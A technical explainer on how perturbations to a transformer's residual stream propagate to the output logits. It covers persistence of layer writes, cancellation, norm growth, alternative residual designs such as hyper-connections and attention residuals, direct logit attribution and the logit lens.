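# How perturbations travel through a transformer's residual stream to its output logits, and when a linear approximation holds

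## How a transformer turns tokens into logits

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models, takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At every position in the text the network holds a vector, the residual stream, and each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result to it. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers often change the vector partway through and look at how the logits change. They may add a direction that represents a concept, remove one component's contribution, or copy in a vector from a different text. Under some conditions, which depend on how the layers work, the remaining layers together act almost like a single matrix, and this makes the effect on the logits easier to predict.

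Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), an Anthropic paper that treats a transformer as a set of parts that read from and write to the residual stream.

### One token's way through the network

The last token of the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", an example from Zhang and Nanda's *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), is "in". The network first looks up a vector for this token in a table called the embedding matrix. This vector is h_0, the residual stream before any layer has acted. It has 4,096 coordinates in Gaperon, a LLaMA-style model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) analyzes. At this stage, the vector holds little more than the token's identity, and nothing about Paris or towers.

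The stream then passes through a stack of blocks (32 in Gaperon). A block has two layers, an attention layer and then an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward layer). Each works on a normalized copy of the stream and adds its output to the stream itself:

u = h_l + Attn(norm(h_l))

h_(l+1) = u + MLP(norm(u))

Here h_l is the stream after l blocks and u is its value halfway through the next one. With f_l(h_l) for everything the block adds, the attention output plus the MLP output, the two lines shrink to one:

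h_(l+1) = h_l + f_l(h_l)

Attention uses vectors from other positions, so the h_l inside the brackets stands for the vectors at all positions up to the current one. Some papers count each attention layer and each MLP layer separately. The equation still holds, with f_l as the output of the single layer. The write of a layer, or of part of a layer, is the vector it adds to the stream.

**Normalization** keeps the numbers that enter a layer at a steady size. The older version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. Most current open models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the coordinates without subtracting the mean (Raschka, *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, 2025, updated to April 2026).

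**Attention** is the only route from one position to another. An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel and whose outputs add up. Write x_i for the normalized stream at position i. A head working at position i does the following:

1. It multiplies x_i by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and multiplies x_j, for every position j up to and including i, by W_K to get a key.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides by the square root of the key's length in coordinates. This gives one score per position.
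3. It puts the scores through softmax, which exponentiates them and divides by their sum. The results p_ij are positive and add up to 1. They are the attention pattern.
4. It multiplies each x_j by a value matrix W_V, averages the results with the weights p_ij, and multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O. The product is the head's write.

When a head at "in" puts most of its weight on "Tower", it adds a transformed copy of the stream at "Tower" to the stream at "in". Heads cannot attend to later positions, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt.

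**The MLP** works on each position by itself. It multiplies the normalized stream by a matrix W_in, applies an activation function g to every resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix W_out. The numbers after g are the neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has coordinates in models of the GPT family. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the same computation as a sum over neurons:

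MLP(x) = Σ_k g(w_k · x) v_k

Each w_k acts as a pattern detector, and v_k is the vector that neuron k writes, scaled by how strongly the pattern is present.

After the last block, number L, comes one more normalization and then the unembedding matrix W_U:

logits = W_U norm(h_L)

W_U has one row per vocabulary token, and a token's logit is the dot product of its row with the normalized stream. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities. During generation, only the logits at the final position are used, so here the prediction is read from the vector that began as the embedding of "in". Simplified accounts, including the primer, often omit the final normalization and apply W_U directly to h_L. Real models have this normalization, and *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) includes it when working out how a change in the stream shifts the logits.

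The arrangement above is called pre-norm. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (Chen and Wei, 2026) describes it as the default in modern language models, citing GPT-3, PaLM and LLaMA. The original 2017 transformer was post-norm. It normalized the sum, h_(l+1) = norm(h_l + f_l(h_l)), which rescaled the entire stream at every layer. The label "post-norm" has since become ambiguous. *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists Mistral 7B, LLaMA-3 8B and GPT-OSS 20B as pre-norm and OLMo 2 as post-norm, but Raschka points out that OLMo 2 normalizes a layer's output before adding it to the stream. Gemma 3 normalizes both the input and the output of each layer. In both models the stream still follows h_(l+1) = h_l + f_l(h_l), with the output normalization included in f_l, so most of what holds for pre-norm models also holds for them.

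### Which steps are linear

A map is linear if doubling the input doubles the output and if the output for a sum of two inputs is the sum of their separate outputs. Every linear map between vectors is multiplication by a fixed matrix M. Since M(h + d) = Mh + Md, adding d to the input changes the output by Md, whatever h is. Many steps in a network also add a fixed bias vector, which strictly makes them affine rather than linear. Subtracting one output from another cancels the bias, so it doesn't affect the change in output.

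Much of a transformer is linear: the embedding, the addition of each write to the stream, each head's value and output projections, the matrices W_in and W_out on their own, and the unembedding. Every block also contains a few kinds of nonlinear operation. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) lists them for current models as normalization, softmax attention and gated activation functions.

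Normalization is not linear, because doubling h also doubles the number that divides it, so the normalized copy stays the same (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid division by zero). Elhage and colleagues note that everything in LayerNorm except this division, including the subtraction of the mean, is a fixed affine map that can be merged into the neighbouring matrices.

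With the attention pattern fixed, a head's output is a weighted sum of matrix products, so it is linear in the vectors the head reads. When the pattern can change, attention is nonlinear even without the softmax. The score in step 2 is a product of two stream vectors, so doubling both would quadruple it, and the resulting weights then multiply values that also depend on the stream. *Formulation*, a set of course notes (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024), correctly states that fixing the pattern makes the layer linear, but slightly overstates the layer's linearity in describing every operation apart from softmax as linear.

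The activation function makes the MLP nonlinear. The simplest, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. If a neuron's input is -1, its output is 0. Adding 2 to the input raises the output by 1, but adding another 2 raises it by 2, so equal changes to the input can have unequal effects. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU that also bends near zero. Newer models mostly use SwiGLU, a gated form that adds a second source of nonlinearity by multiplying one projection of the stream by another.

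Many recent models also replace the single MLP in a block with a set of MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. In Raschka's account of DeepSeek V3, each such layer has 256 experts, of which nine act on each token, eight selected by the router and one that is always on. Routing is another nonlinear step, and an abrupt one, because a small change in the residual stream can switch a token from one expert to another.

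It helps to see what would follow if none of this were there. Suppose every block multiplied the stream by some matrix M_l and added the result, and there were no normalization. The logits would then be

W_U (I + M_(L-1)) ⋯ (I + M_1)(I + M_0) h_0

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The effect of a change at any layer would be a product of known matrices, exact for changes of every size and for every prompt. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, multiply such a product out into 2^L separate paths from input to output, one for each choice of which blocks to go through and which to skip. For real, nonlinear blocks their expansion has a remainder, which in general does not vanish even when they add higher-order terms.

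### Why effects are measured on logits

Softmax gives token v, with logit z_v, the probability exp(z_v) / Σ_w exp(z_w). Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. The absolute value of a logit is therefore not meaningful by itself. A common measure is the logit difference, one token's logit minus another's, which cancels any such constant and equals the difference between the two tokens' log-probabilities. For the prompt above, one could use "Paris" minus "Rome". In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) use "has" minus "have" to trace which earlier word determines whether a verb is singular or plural in GPT-2 Small. In their example, that word is "report", the head of the subject.

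Although probabilities are the model's final output, they are an awkward measure of a perturbation's effect, because the same change in a logit changes a probability by very different amounts depending on where it starts. Adding 2 to a token's logit, with the others held constant, raises its probability from 50% to 88%, but from 99% only to about 99.9%. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a range of 1 to 40 percentage points for a logit change of that size. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) calculates that going from 99% to 99.9999%, a change of less than one percentage point, takes an extra 9.22 on the logit.

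Each component's contribution is also easier to isolate in logits than in probabilities. The residual stream is a sum of what the components write, and apart from the final normalization, the logits are a linear function of that sum. If we ignore the normalization, a head that always writes the same vector contributes the same amount to a logit difference whatever the other components write, but its contribution to a probability depends on all of them.

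Choosing to measure logit difference or probability can change what an experiment finds. Zhang and Nanda studied GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They used activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another run and measures the change in the output. Earlier work had identified two attention heads that push against the right name. Zhang and Nanda detected both using logit difference, but only one using probability. In the patched runs, an altered prompt had already reduced the right name's probability to 0.03 on average, and a head that pushes against the name can't lower it by more than that. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005, and they could detect both heads using logit difference but neither using probability.

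Logit difference can also mislead, because it rises whether the first token's logit increases or the second's decreases. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that if the model had favoured the wrong answer, an intervention that simply damages the model can look like progress towards the right one. They advise checking the individual logits as well.

### Perturbations, and a stream with two coordinates

A perturbation is a vector added to the residual stream at a chosen layer and position, with everything before it unchanged:

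h_l → h_l + a d

The vector d gives the direction, and the number a gives the scale. Experimenters often set the scale relative to the stream. For instance, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) multiplies a direction of length 1 by the typical length of the stream at the chosen layer and by an adjustable strength. It adds the result to the stream of OLMo 3 32B, which has 64 blocks, at every token of one sentence. Other experiments perturb several places at once. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) adds vectors at three layers, at all positions, and again at each step of generation, to shift the emotional content of the model's text.

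Interventions that don't look like additions can also be written as adding a vector d to the stream. Deleting a head's output is the same as adding its negative, and replacing the stream vector h_l with a vector h′ from another run is the same as adding h′ - h_l. These interventions differ in the size and direction of d, and in whether the resulting vector would ever occur on ordinary text.

The central question is then simple to state. Add a vector at a middle layer: what happens to the logits? Write F_l for all the computation from h_l to the logits. The change is

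F_l(h_l + a d) - F_l(h_l)

and a linear approximation replaces it with a M d for some matrix M. Calculus offers one candidate for M, the Jacobian, which is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to h_l, but there are others, and they differ in what they leave out and in whether one matrix has to serve for a single prompt or for all of them. The perturbation can also travel sideways. Attention carries it to later positions, so that, as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes, a small change at one position shifts the final stream there and at every position after it. Earlier positions stay exactly as they were.

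In a toy example, the stream has two coordinates and the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B. Token A's logit is the first coordinate and token B's is the second, so W_U is the identity matrix. The example has no normalization unless stated. When the stream is h = (3, 4), the logits are 3 and 4, and the logit difference, A minus B, is -1. Softmax gives B a probability of about 73%.

Now let d = (1, 0) and a = 2, and add a d just before the unembedding. The stream becomes (5, 4), the logit difference rises from -1 to +1, and A becomes the more likely token, with a probability of 73%. Adding (1, 1) instead gives (4, 5), which raises both logits and leaves the difference at -1. Because only the unembedding follows, the linear calculation is exact for a perturbation of any size. If we add the same (2, 0) at a middle layer, the later blocks receive (5, 4) instead of (3, 4). Whatever they add in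 response also affects the logits, so the final change in the difference may be more than 2, less than 2, or negative.

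## Why what one layer writes remains in later layers

In the toy example, the vector (2, 0) that we added at a middle layer is still part of the stream at the end, whatever the later blocks do, because they can only add to it. The same goes for every vector that a layer writes. Applying h_(l+1) = h_l + f_l(h_l) from the first block to the last gives

h_L = h_0 + f_0(h_0) + f_1(h_1) + ⋯ + f_(L-1)(h_(L-1))

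The final residual stream is the embedding plus everything the blocks added, each term with weight 1. At any earlier point, the stream is the same sum with only the terms added so far. For example, the stream that enters block 20 is the embedding plus what blocks 0 to 19 added.

In a network without skip connections, h_(l+1) = f_l(h_l), so each layer's output replaces its input. What layer 3 computes reaches layer 10 only if every layer in between reproduces it. In a transformer, the layers in between don't have to reproduce it. Elhage and colleagues say that information written to the stream "persists in a subspace unless another layer actively deletes it", where a subspace is a set of directions in the stream.

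### Virtual weights

Their argument also depends on how layers read the stream. The first thing a layer does, after normalization, is multiply the stream by a matrix, which acts on each term of the sum separately. Take a neuron in block 20 whose detector is the vector w. If we ignore normalization and the attention layer of block 20 itself, the neuron's input is

w · h_20 = w · h_0 + w · f_0(h_0) + ⋯ + w · f_19(h_19)

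Each earlier block contributes separately, and block 3's contribution doesn't have to pass through blocks 4 to 19. If n is the vector of neuron activations in block 3's MLP, that MLP writes W_out n, which contributes W_in W_out n to the neurons of block 20. Elhage and colleagues call products like W_in W_out virtual weights. They act as a connection between two layers that may be far apart, although the model stores no such matrix. An attention head has three sets of virtual weights from each earlier layer, for its queries, keys and values.

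In the stream with two coordinates, suppose an early neuron writes the vector (1, 1). Its virtual weight to a later neuron with the detector (2, -1) is 2 - 1 = 1. If the detector is (1, -1) instead, the virtual weight is 0, so the early neuron has no direct influence on the later one. In a stream with thousands of coordinates, there can be many pairs of layers that don't interact directly. Attention heads often work with only 64 or 128 dimensions each, so two heads can easily write to separate subspaces.

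For a single input, normalization preserves the proportions between the layers' contributions, because RMSNorm divides the entire sum by one number. But that number depends on everything in the stream, so a large write by one layer reduces what later layers receive from all the others.

### What "persists" can mean

People use "remains" to mean at least three different things about a layer's write. The write is *present* if it is a term in the sum that forms the later stream, *readable* if some fixed linear readout recovers it from a later stream, and *effective* if the logits would be different without it.

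With a plain skip connection, every write is present forever. This follows from the architecture and needs no experiment, but it also says rather little. John Hewitt makes this objection in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short note on what the additive structure does and doesn't guarantee. If we add d to the stream at layer l, the later blocks receive different inputs and write different things, so the change in the final stream is

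h′_L - h_L = d + Σ_(j≥l) [f_j(h′_j) - f_j(h_j)]

where the primes mark the run with the perturbation. The vector d appears with weight 1. The terms in brackets can be anything, including something close to -d. Hewitt adds that a network without skip connections can also be written as a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with weight 1 on the most recent layer and 0 on the rest.

I think this last point goes too far as an argument about persistence, because the skip connection is exactly what makes the weight 1 rather than 0. But Hewitt is right that the skip connection doesn't provide a linear relation between d and the result. Hewitt also grants that residual connections probably make it easier for training to find functions on which additive changes work well, so whether such changes succeed would be an empirical matter.

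A write can be readable in the stream and have no effect, if it lies in a direction that no later layer or row of the unembedding reads. Conversely, if layer 5 uses something that layer 3 wrote and layer 8 then cancels layer 3's write, the original write is no longer readable at the end of the network, but it has still influenced the logits through what layer 5 wrote in response.

### Layers that erase earlier writes

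A 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues reported signs of such cancellation. Some MLP neurons had output vectors pointing almost opposite to their own detectors, so a neuron that detected a direction in the stream would subtract it. Some attention heads attended mainly to the current token and had matrices W_O W_V with large negative eigenvalues, which turn certain vectors into negative multiples of themselves. Elhage and colleagues suggested that these neurons and heads perform "memory management", clearing space for later layers, but noted that they might delete information only under certain conditions.

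Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a GPT-2-style model with four layers and a stream of 512 coordinates. They followed the output b of one attention head in the first layer, and measured how much of it remained in a later stream h with the projection ratio

(h · b) / ‖b‖²

The ratio is 1 if all of b remains and nothing else has been added along its direction, and 0 if later writes have cancelled it. Over 300 samples of the training data, the median ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction to b, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of b.

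To check whether these heads write against b by coincidence, Janiak and colleagues subtracted b from the stream that the six heads used to compute their values, and changed nothing else. The ratio after the third layer's attention was then 0.91 instead of 0.12, so the heads read the earlier head's output and write its negative. Both vectors are present in the sum, but a readout along b is almost zero. A method such as direct logit attribution, which measures each component's write separately, can therefore attribute to the early head an influence that later heads have removed.

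The paper notes that this is one head in one small model. The evidence for larger models is less direct. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, computed the cosine similarity between what each layer of Llama 3.1 70B writes and the stream it writes to. A negative value means that the write reduces the stream's component along the write's direction. The values were mostly positive in an early phase, then negative for most layers in the first half of the model. Around the middle they became positive, so later layers tended to strengthen what was already there. Because the measure compares a write with the whole stream, it can't show which earlier layer's contribution was reduced. Csordás, Manning and Potts also warn that if a layer removes one thing and adds an unrelated one, the measure will show only the removal.

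### More writes than dimensions

What a layer writes can also become hard to read without any layer cancelling it. Suppose three neurons write to a two-coordinate stream along the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the stream is (2, 1), the first neuron may have written 2 and the second 1, or the first and third may have written 1 each. No readout can distinguish these cases, and the same problem arises whenever neurons write along more directions than the stream has coordinates.

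Real models have far more neurons than the residual stream has coordinates. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a 50-layer model in which each layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates. The first 25 layers then contain 100 times as many neurons as there are coordinates to hold their output. Elhage and colleagues describe the coordinates as a kind of bandwidth that should be in very high demand.

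Many writes can share the residual stream and remain readable because most neurons write little or nothing on a given token, and because a high-dimensional space has room for a great many almost perpendicular directions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, in magnitude. If the stream also contains 100 other writes of the same size in random directions, reading a write along its own direction gives its value with an error of about 16%. With 4,096 other writes, the error is about as large as the value itself. Trained models don't choose their directions at random, so these numbers only show how the interference grows. Whether a particular write remains readable depends on what else the model writes on that input.

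### The stream gets longer

When a layer adds f to the stream h, the squared length of the result is

‖h + f‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖f‖² + 2 h · f

so the stream gets longer unless the write points far enough against it. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes this as a geometric bias and adds that a positive h · f is natural, since the layer computes its output from the stream in the first place. If all writes had length 1 and were perpendicular to each other, the length after L writes would be √L. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) uses the same calculation to argue that the next layer would then have to write a vector of length about √L to be able to overwrite what is there.

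Measured growth can be faster than that. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found that the length of the residual stream in GPT2-XL, which has 48 blocks, grows by about 4.5% per block between blocks 5 and 41, and so increases almost fivefold. Several other models also had long stretches of exponential growth, although the length fell in places in some EleutherAI models.

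*The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) derives exponential growth of the residual stream's norm for a network without normalization, where a stream with a larger norm makes each layer write a larger vector. But normalization gives every layer an input of about the same size, so later layers must have some other way to write larger vectors. In GPT2-XL, Heimersheim and Turner found that the value and output matrices of the attention heads grow with depth at about the same rate as the heads' outputs. They found the pattern less clear for the MLPs.

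Their favoured explanation is that a layer can more easily outweigh an old write with larger new ones than cancel it. Suppose the stream contains an old write v and the normalization divides by σ. The layer then receives v/σ, and to remove v it has to multiply by -σ, but the normalization has discarded σ. The layer can learn a typical value and use that instead. On a token where the real σ is 25% above the typical value, the layer leaves 20% of v in place. Where σ is 20% below it, the layer subtracts 125% of v. By contrast, making each new write a bit larger than the last does not require knowing σ.

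In GELU-4L, six heads removed about nine tenths of another head's output in the median case, which suggests that cancellation is not so hard. The share varied, with the middle half of the samples between 70% and 113%. A varying σ would produce such a spread, but Janiak and colleagues didn't test for the cause. Heimersheim and Turner acknowledge that a model might learn to predict the scale, which would also explain why some models' streams shrink.

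In an example from Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, the stream has length 100 and an early MLP adds a vector of length 5. If the stream grows by 5% per layer, its length is 432 after 30 layers, and the MLP's share has fallen from 5% to just over 1%. The vector itself has not changed. If nothing else has been written along its direction, a linear readout still recovers it, and a later layer with large enough input weights can make full use of it. Otherwise it has less and less effect on what later layers compute, and the newer, larger writes interfere more with reading it.

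How much a layer's write counts in later layers depends on its size relative to the other writes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that divides the accumulated sum by the square root of the number of layers so far, which keeps the stream from getting too large. The division shrinks all writes, old and new, by the same factor. Since the next layer normalizes its input, it receives practically what it would have received from the plain sum.

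In Llama 3.1 70B, the later layers' writes don't grow in proportion to the stream. Csordás and colleagues found that the ratio of each layer's write length to the stream's length is fairly steady in the first half, drops sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rises in the last few layers. They mention weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, as a likely reason, because it discourages the bigger writes needed to compensate for a longer stream. An early write is therefore at less of a disadvantage in the second half of this model than it would be if writes grew exponentially.

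Whether growth is bad for a model is an open question. Several recent designs are meant to suppress it, but *LayerRoPE* presents a method that improves models while increasing it. The residual stream of a pre-norm model with 1.3 billion parameters ended up with four times as much variance with the method as without it.

### Removing and reordering blocks

If layers read from a running sum and not just from the previous layer's output, a model should still work after a block is removed. Without block l, the next block receives h_l instead of h_l + f_l(h_l), and h_l still contains all the earlier terms.

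In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single blocks or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, then tested the models on a million tokens of text without retraining. They report that the altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. But deleting the first block or swapping it with the second was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two blocks in the Pythia models. They think of the first block as an extension of the embedding, without which the rest of the network receives input unlike anything it was trained on.

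An appendix to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) also reports that removing any layer except the first barely raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The paper connects this with 2016 work by Veit and colleagues, in which image networks tolerated the removal of layers only when they had skip connections. That comparison is the best reason to attribute the tolerance to skip connections.

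In the middle layers of the models that Lad and colleagues studied, swapping two blocks did less harm than deleting one. After a swap, each block's input has one term missing or one extra, but both blocks still add an output to the stream, and the order of addition doesn't change the sum. If the second block had depended strongly on the first's output, the swap would have done more harm.

More recent experiments show that the tolerance has limits. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) skipped or repeated runs of consecutive layers in Qwen3-8B and measured accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy collapsed whenever the run included layers from both sides of layer 6. Skipping layers lowered accuracy before layer 25 and had roughly no effect after it. Running layers 18 to 22 a second time raised accuracy. A model can use a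 group of layers twice only because the group's input and output are the same kind of vector, and the output still carries the old content.

If a model still works after block 12 is deleted, later blocks can use the rest of the sum. But the result also suggests that block 12's own write had little effect on those texts, and later layers may have partly compensated for the missing write. The deletion experiments therefore support persistence for the stream as a whole, but provide little evidence about whether any individual write persists.

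A test by Csordás and colleagues comes closer to the idea of virtual weights. They removed what one layer wrote from the input to a later layer, left everything in between unchanged, and measured how much the later layer's output changed. In Llama 3.1 70B, a few pairs of layers stood out with strong effects, not all of them close together. Some later layers therefore respond directly to what a distant layer wrote.

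They also skipped layers and let the change propagate. Skipping a layer in the first half altered what many later layers wrote. Skipping one in the second half had little influence on what later layers wrote, even though it changed the final prediction about as much. This suggests that late layers mostly add their own corrections to the output and depend little on one another, which is useful for predicting the effect of a perturbation. The test used ten examples from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, so it would be worth repeating on other kinds of text.

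### Each position has its own sum

The unrolled sum applies to one position. In the Eiffel Tower prompt, everything the layers write at "Tower" stays in the stream at "Tower", and the final logits at that position predict the word after "Tower". The prediction of the word after the prompt comes from the sum at "in", which does not include what the layers wrote at "Tower" as a term.

Only attention can carry a write from position j to another position i. A head at i does this by adding p_ij W_O W_V x_j to the stream there, where p_ij is its attention weight on j and x_j is the normalized stream at j. Since x_j contains all earlier writes at j, the head can carry any of them, but only to the extent that W_V preserves their directions. A head with 128 dimensions discards most of a 4,096-dimensional stream. The carried information becomes a new write at i, transformed and scaled, and persists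 there from then on.

A vector can reach other token positions only in a later layer than the one that wrote it. One written in block 25 of 32 can reach them only through the attention heads of the last few blocks. One written by the final MLP can't reach them at all, so it can affect the rest of the text only by changing which token the model generates.

In practice, later positions seem to stop using what earlier positions wrote well before the last block. Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer at all positions up to a chosen point and measured the effect on the positions after it. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping layers in the second half barely affected those positions, apart from a few layers near the top. In another experiment, on the 8B version of the model, they replaced the stream at one token with an average over many texts, which removes what is specific to that token. On an arithmetic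 problem, this changed the answer if they did it in the first half of the network and hardly mattered afterwards. In the second half, the information about the token was presumably still in the stream at its own position, since the skip connection carries it forward, but later positions no longer used it.

### When the skip connection is not an identity

Everything so far depends on h_l entering the next stream with weight 1. This doesn't hold for some transformers, including, since 2026, some of the largest open models.

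In the original post-norm design, every normalization rescales all the old writes. If the stream and the new write are perpendicular and equally long, their sum is √2 times as long, so the normalization divides every old write by √2. An old write then halves every two layers and is down to about 3% of its original size after ten, while each new write is added at full size. In GPT2-XL, where the stream grows by 4.5% per block, an old write's share of the stream takes about 16 blocks to halve. Some later post-norm designs, such as DeepNorm, multiply the old stream by a constant α before adding the new write. With α = 3 and the same assumption about lengths and directions, 59% of an old write remains after ten layers. The final stream is still a weighted sum of the writes, but the weights depend on the input, and so does how much of a perturbation remains, even if no layer responds to it.

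#### Several streams in parallel

Hyper-connections keep several streams at each position, usually four, and mix them at every layer. If the rows of the matrix X_l are the streams, the update is

X_(l+1) = B_l X_l + C_l f_l(A_l X_l)

A_l combines the streams into one input for the layer, C_l distributes the layer's output across the streams, and B_l mixes the old streams with each other. An old write is therefore multiplied by every B between the layer that wrote it and the layer that reads it. The DeepSeek paper *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a model with 27 billion parameters, the product of these mixing matrices amplified signals by a factor of up to 3,000, compared with exactly 1 for a plain skip connection, and training became unstable.

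Manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) solve this by requiring B_l to be doubly stochastic, which means that it has no negative entries and each row and each column adds up to 1. A product of such matrices is also doubly stochastic, so the property holds over any number of layers. Since the columns add up to 1, mixing doesn't change the average of the streams, so the average behaves like an ordinary residual stream in which every write persists with a constant weight.

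B does change how a write is divided among the streams. With two streams and a B that keeps 90% of each and exchanges 10%, a write that starts only in the first stream is divided 90 to 10 after one layer, 82 to 18 after two and about 55 to 45 after ten. This matters because the layers read a weighted combination of the streams, which may not be the average.

DeepSeek uses mHC in its V4 models, which were released on April 24, 2026, according to the model card (DeepSeek, 2026). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report, contains the update rule above. According to Raschka, both V4-Pro and V4-Flash have four streams per token, and a learned weighting merges them into one vector before the final normalization. V4.1-Flash also has four streams but computes the weights for A at a different point.

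Adding a vector d to all four streams of such a model comes close to the ordinary case. The mixing leaves d unchanged because each row of B also adds up to 1. Adding d may still change how the rest of the content is mixed, since the model computes B from its current input. If we add d to only one stream, it spreads to the others as it passes through the layers.

#### Choosing among earlier outputs

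Attention residuals, from the Chinese company Moonshot, give up the running sum. In *Attention Residuals* (2026), the Kimi Team at Moonshot argue that a single sum mixes all earlier outputs together, so that a later layer can't get back what the mixing has lost. Their model stores the outputs separately, and each layer computes its own input from them:

h_l = Σ_i α_(i→l) v_i

Here v_0 is the embedding and each other v_i is the output of an earlier layer. The weights α come from a softmax over depth and add up to 1. Each layer has a learned vector, and the dot product of that vector with the normalized v_i determines the layer's weight on v_i. A layer may give almost no weight to a write that a much later layer weights nearly fully.

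Storing every layer's output takes a lot of memory in large models, so the version that Moonshot tested at scale adds outputs as usual within groups of layers and applies the softmax to the group sums. The test model has 48 billion parameters and 54 layers, counting attention and MLP layers separately, in nine groups of six. With ordinary skip connections, the output size grew steadily with depth. With attention residuals, it grew only within each group and reset at the start of the next.

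In a smaller model, each layer learned to give most weight to the layer just before it, but the embedding kept some weight throughout, and a few layers drew on much earlier ones. When the Kimi Team restricted each layer to the eight most recent outputs and the embedding, almost all of the benefit disappeared. The loss was 1.764, compared with 1.737 with access to all layers and 1.766 with ordinary skip connections. Access to distant layers therefore helped this model, though it may matter less in models trained with a plain sum from the start.

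Moonshot has since used attention residuals in Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters (Kimi, 2026). Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, gives July 27, 2026 as the release date for its weights. The report on *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another model with the grouped version, in groups of eight layers. Not every Kimi model uses the method, however. Moonshot tested it on the Kimi Linear architecture, but the released Kimi Linear checkpoint has ordinary residual addition (Raschka, *Attention Residuals*).

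In these models, we have to specify where a perturbation d is added. If we add d to h_l, only layer l receives it, because the next layer computes its input afresh from the stored outputs. For d to persist roughly as it does in a standard residual stream, we would have to add it to a stored output v_i. That changes the direction of v_i, and therefore the weight that each later layer gives to v_i and, through the softmax, to all the other outputs. The path that carries d forward is therefore nonlinear even before any attention or MLP layer processes it.

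## The direct path to the logits and the final normalization

The simplest way to predict what a perturbation does to the logits is to assume that no later layer responds to it. Suppose we add d to the residual stream at a middle layer, and every later layer writes exactly what it would have written anyway. The skip connections carry d forward with weight 1, so the final stream is h_L + d, and the logits change by

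W_U norm(h_L + d) - W_U norm(h_L)

The direct effect of a perturbation is the change in the logits when the outputs of the later layers are held fixed. The total effect is the change in the logits when those outputs are recomputed from the perturbed residual stream.

If we also ignore the final normalization, the direct effect is W_U d. The same matrix then applies at every layer and for every prompt, so we can calculate the result without running the model. In the toy example, adding (2, 0) at any layer raises A's logit by 2.

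### Direct logit attribution

The same assumption lets us divide a logit among the components that produced it. With u_t for token t's row in W_U, Ferrando and colleagues, who leave out the final normalization, write the token's logit as

z_t = u_t · h_0 + u_t · f_0(h_0) + ⋯ + u_t · f_(L-1)(h_(L-1))

Each term is the contribution of the embedding or of one block. Researchers call this decomposition direct logit attribution. We can divide a block's term among its heads and neurons, and a head's term among the positions it reads from. To decompose the logit difference between tokens A and B, we replace u_t with u_A - u_B.

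Suppose that in the toy example the embedding is (1, 1), an attention layer adds (2, 0) and an MLP adds (0, 3), for a sum of (3, 4). The embedding contributes 0 to the logit difference, attention contributes +2 and the MLP contributes -3, which gives the total of -1.

If only a later MLP reads what a head writes, the head's score is zero, even if the prediction depends on that output. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) therefore uses these scores only to rank attention heads, and measures the heads' effects by deleting or replacing what they write.

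Real models do have a final normalization. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) merges everything in it except the division into the unembedding. If we let u_t stand for the merged row, the logit is

z_t = u_t · h_L / σ + constant

where σ is the number that the normalization divides by. The sum still splits into separate contributions if we treat σ as a constant.

### The logit lens

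The logit lens, which dates from 2020, applies the direct path to a whole intermediate state. It takes the stream after layer l and puts it straight through the final normalization and the unembedding:

W_U norm(h_l)

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* derives this from the unrolled sum by setting all later writes to zero. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as the model's prediction if nothing more were added to the stream.

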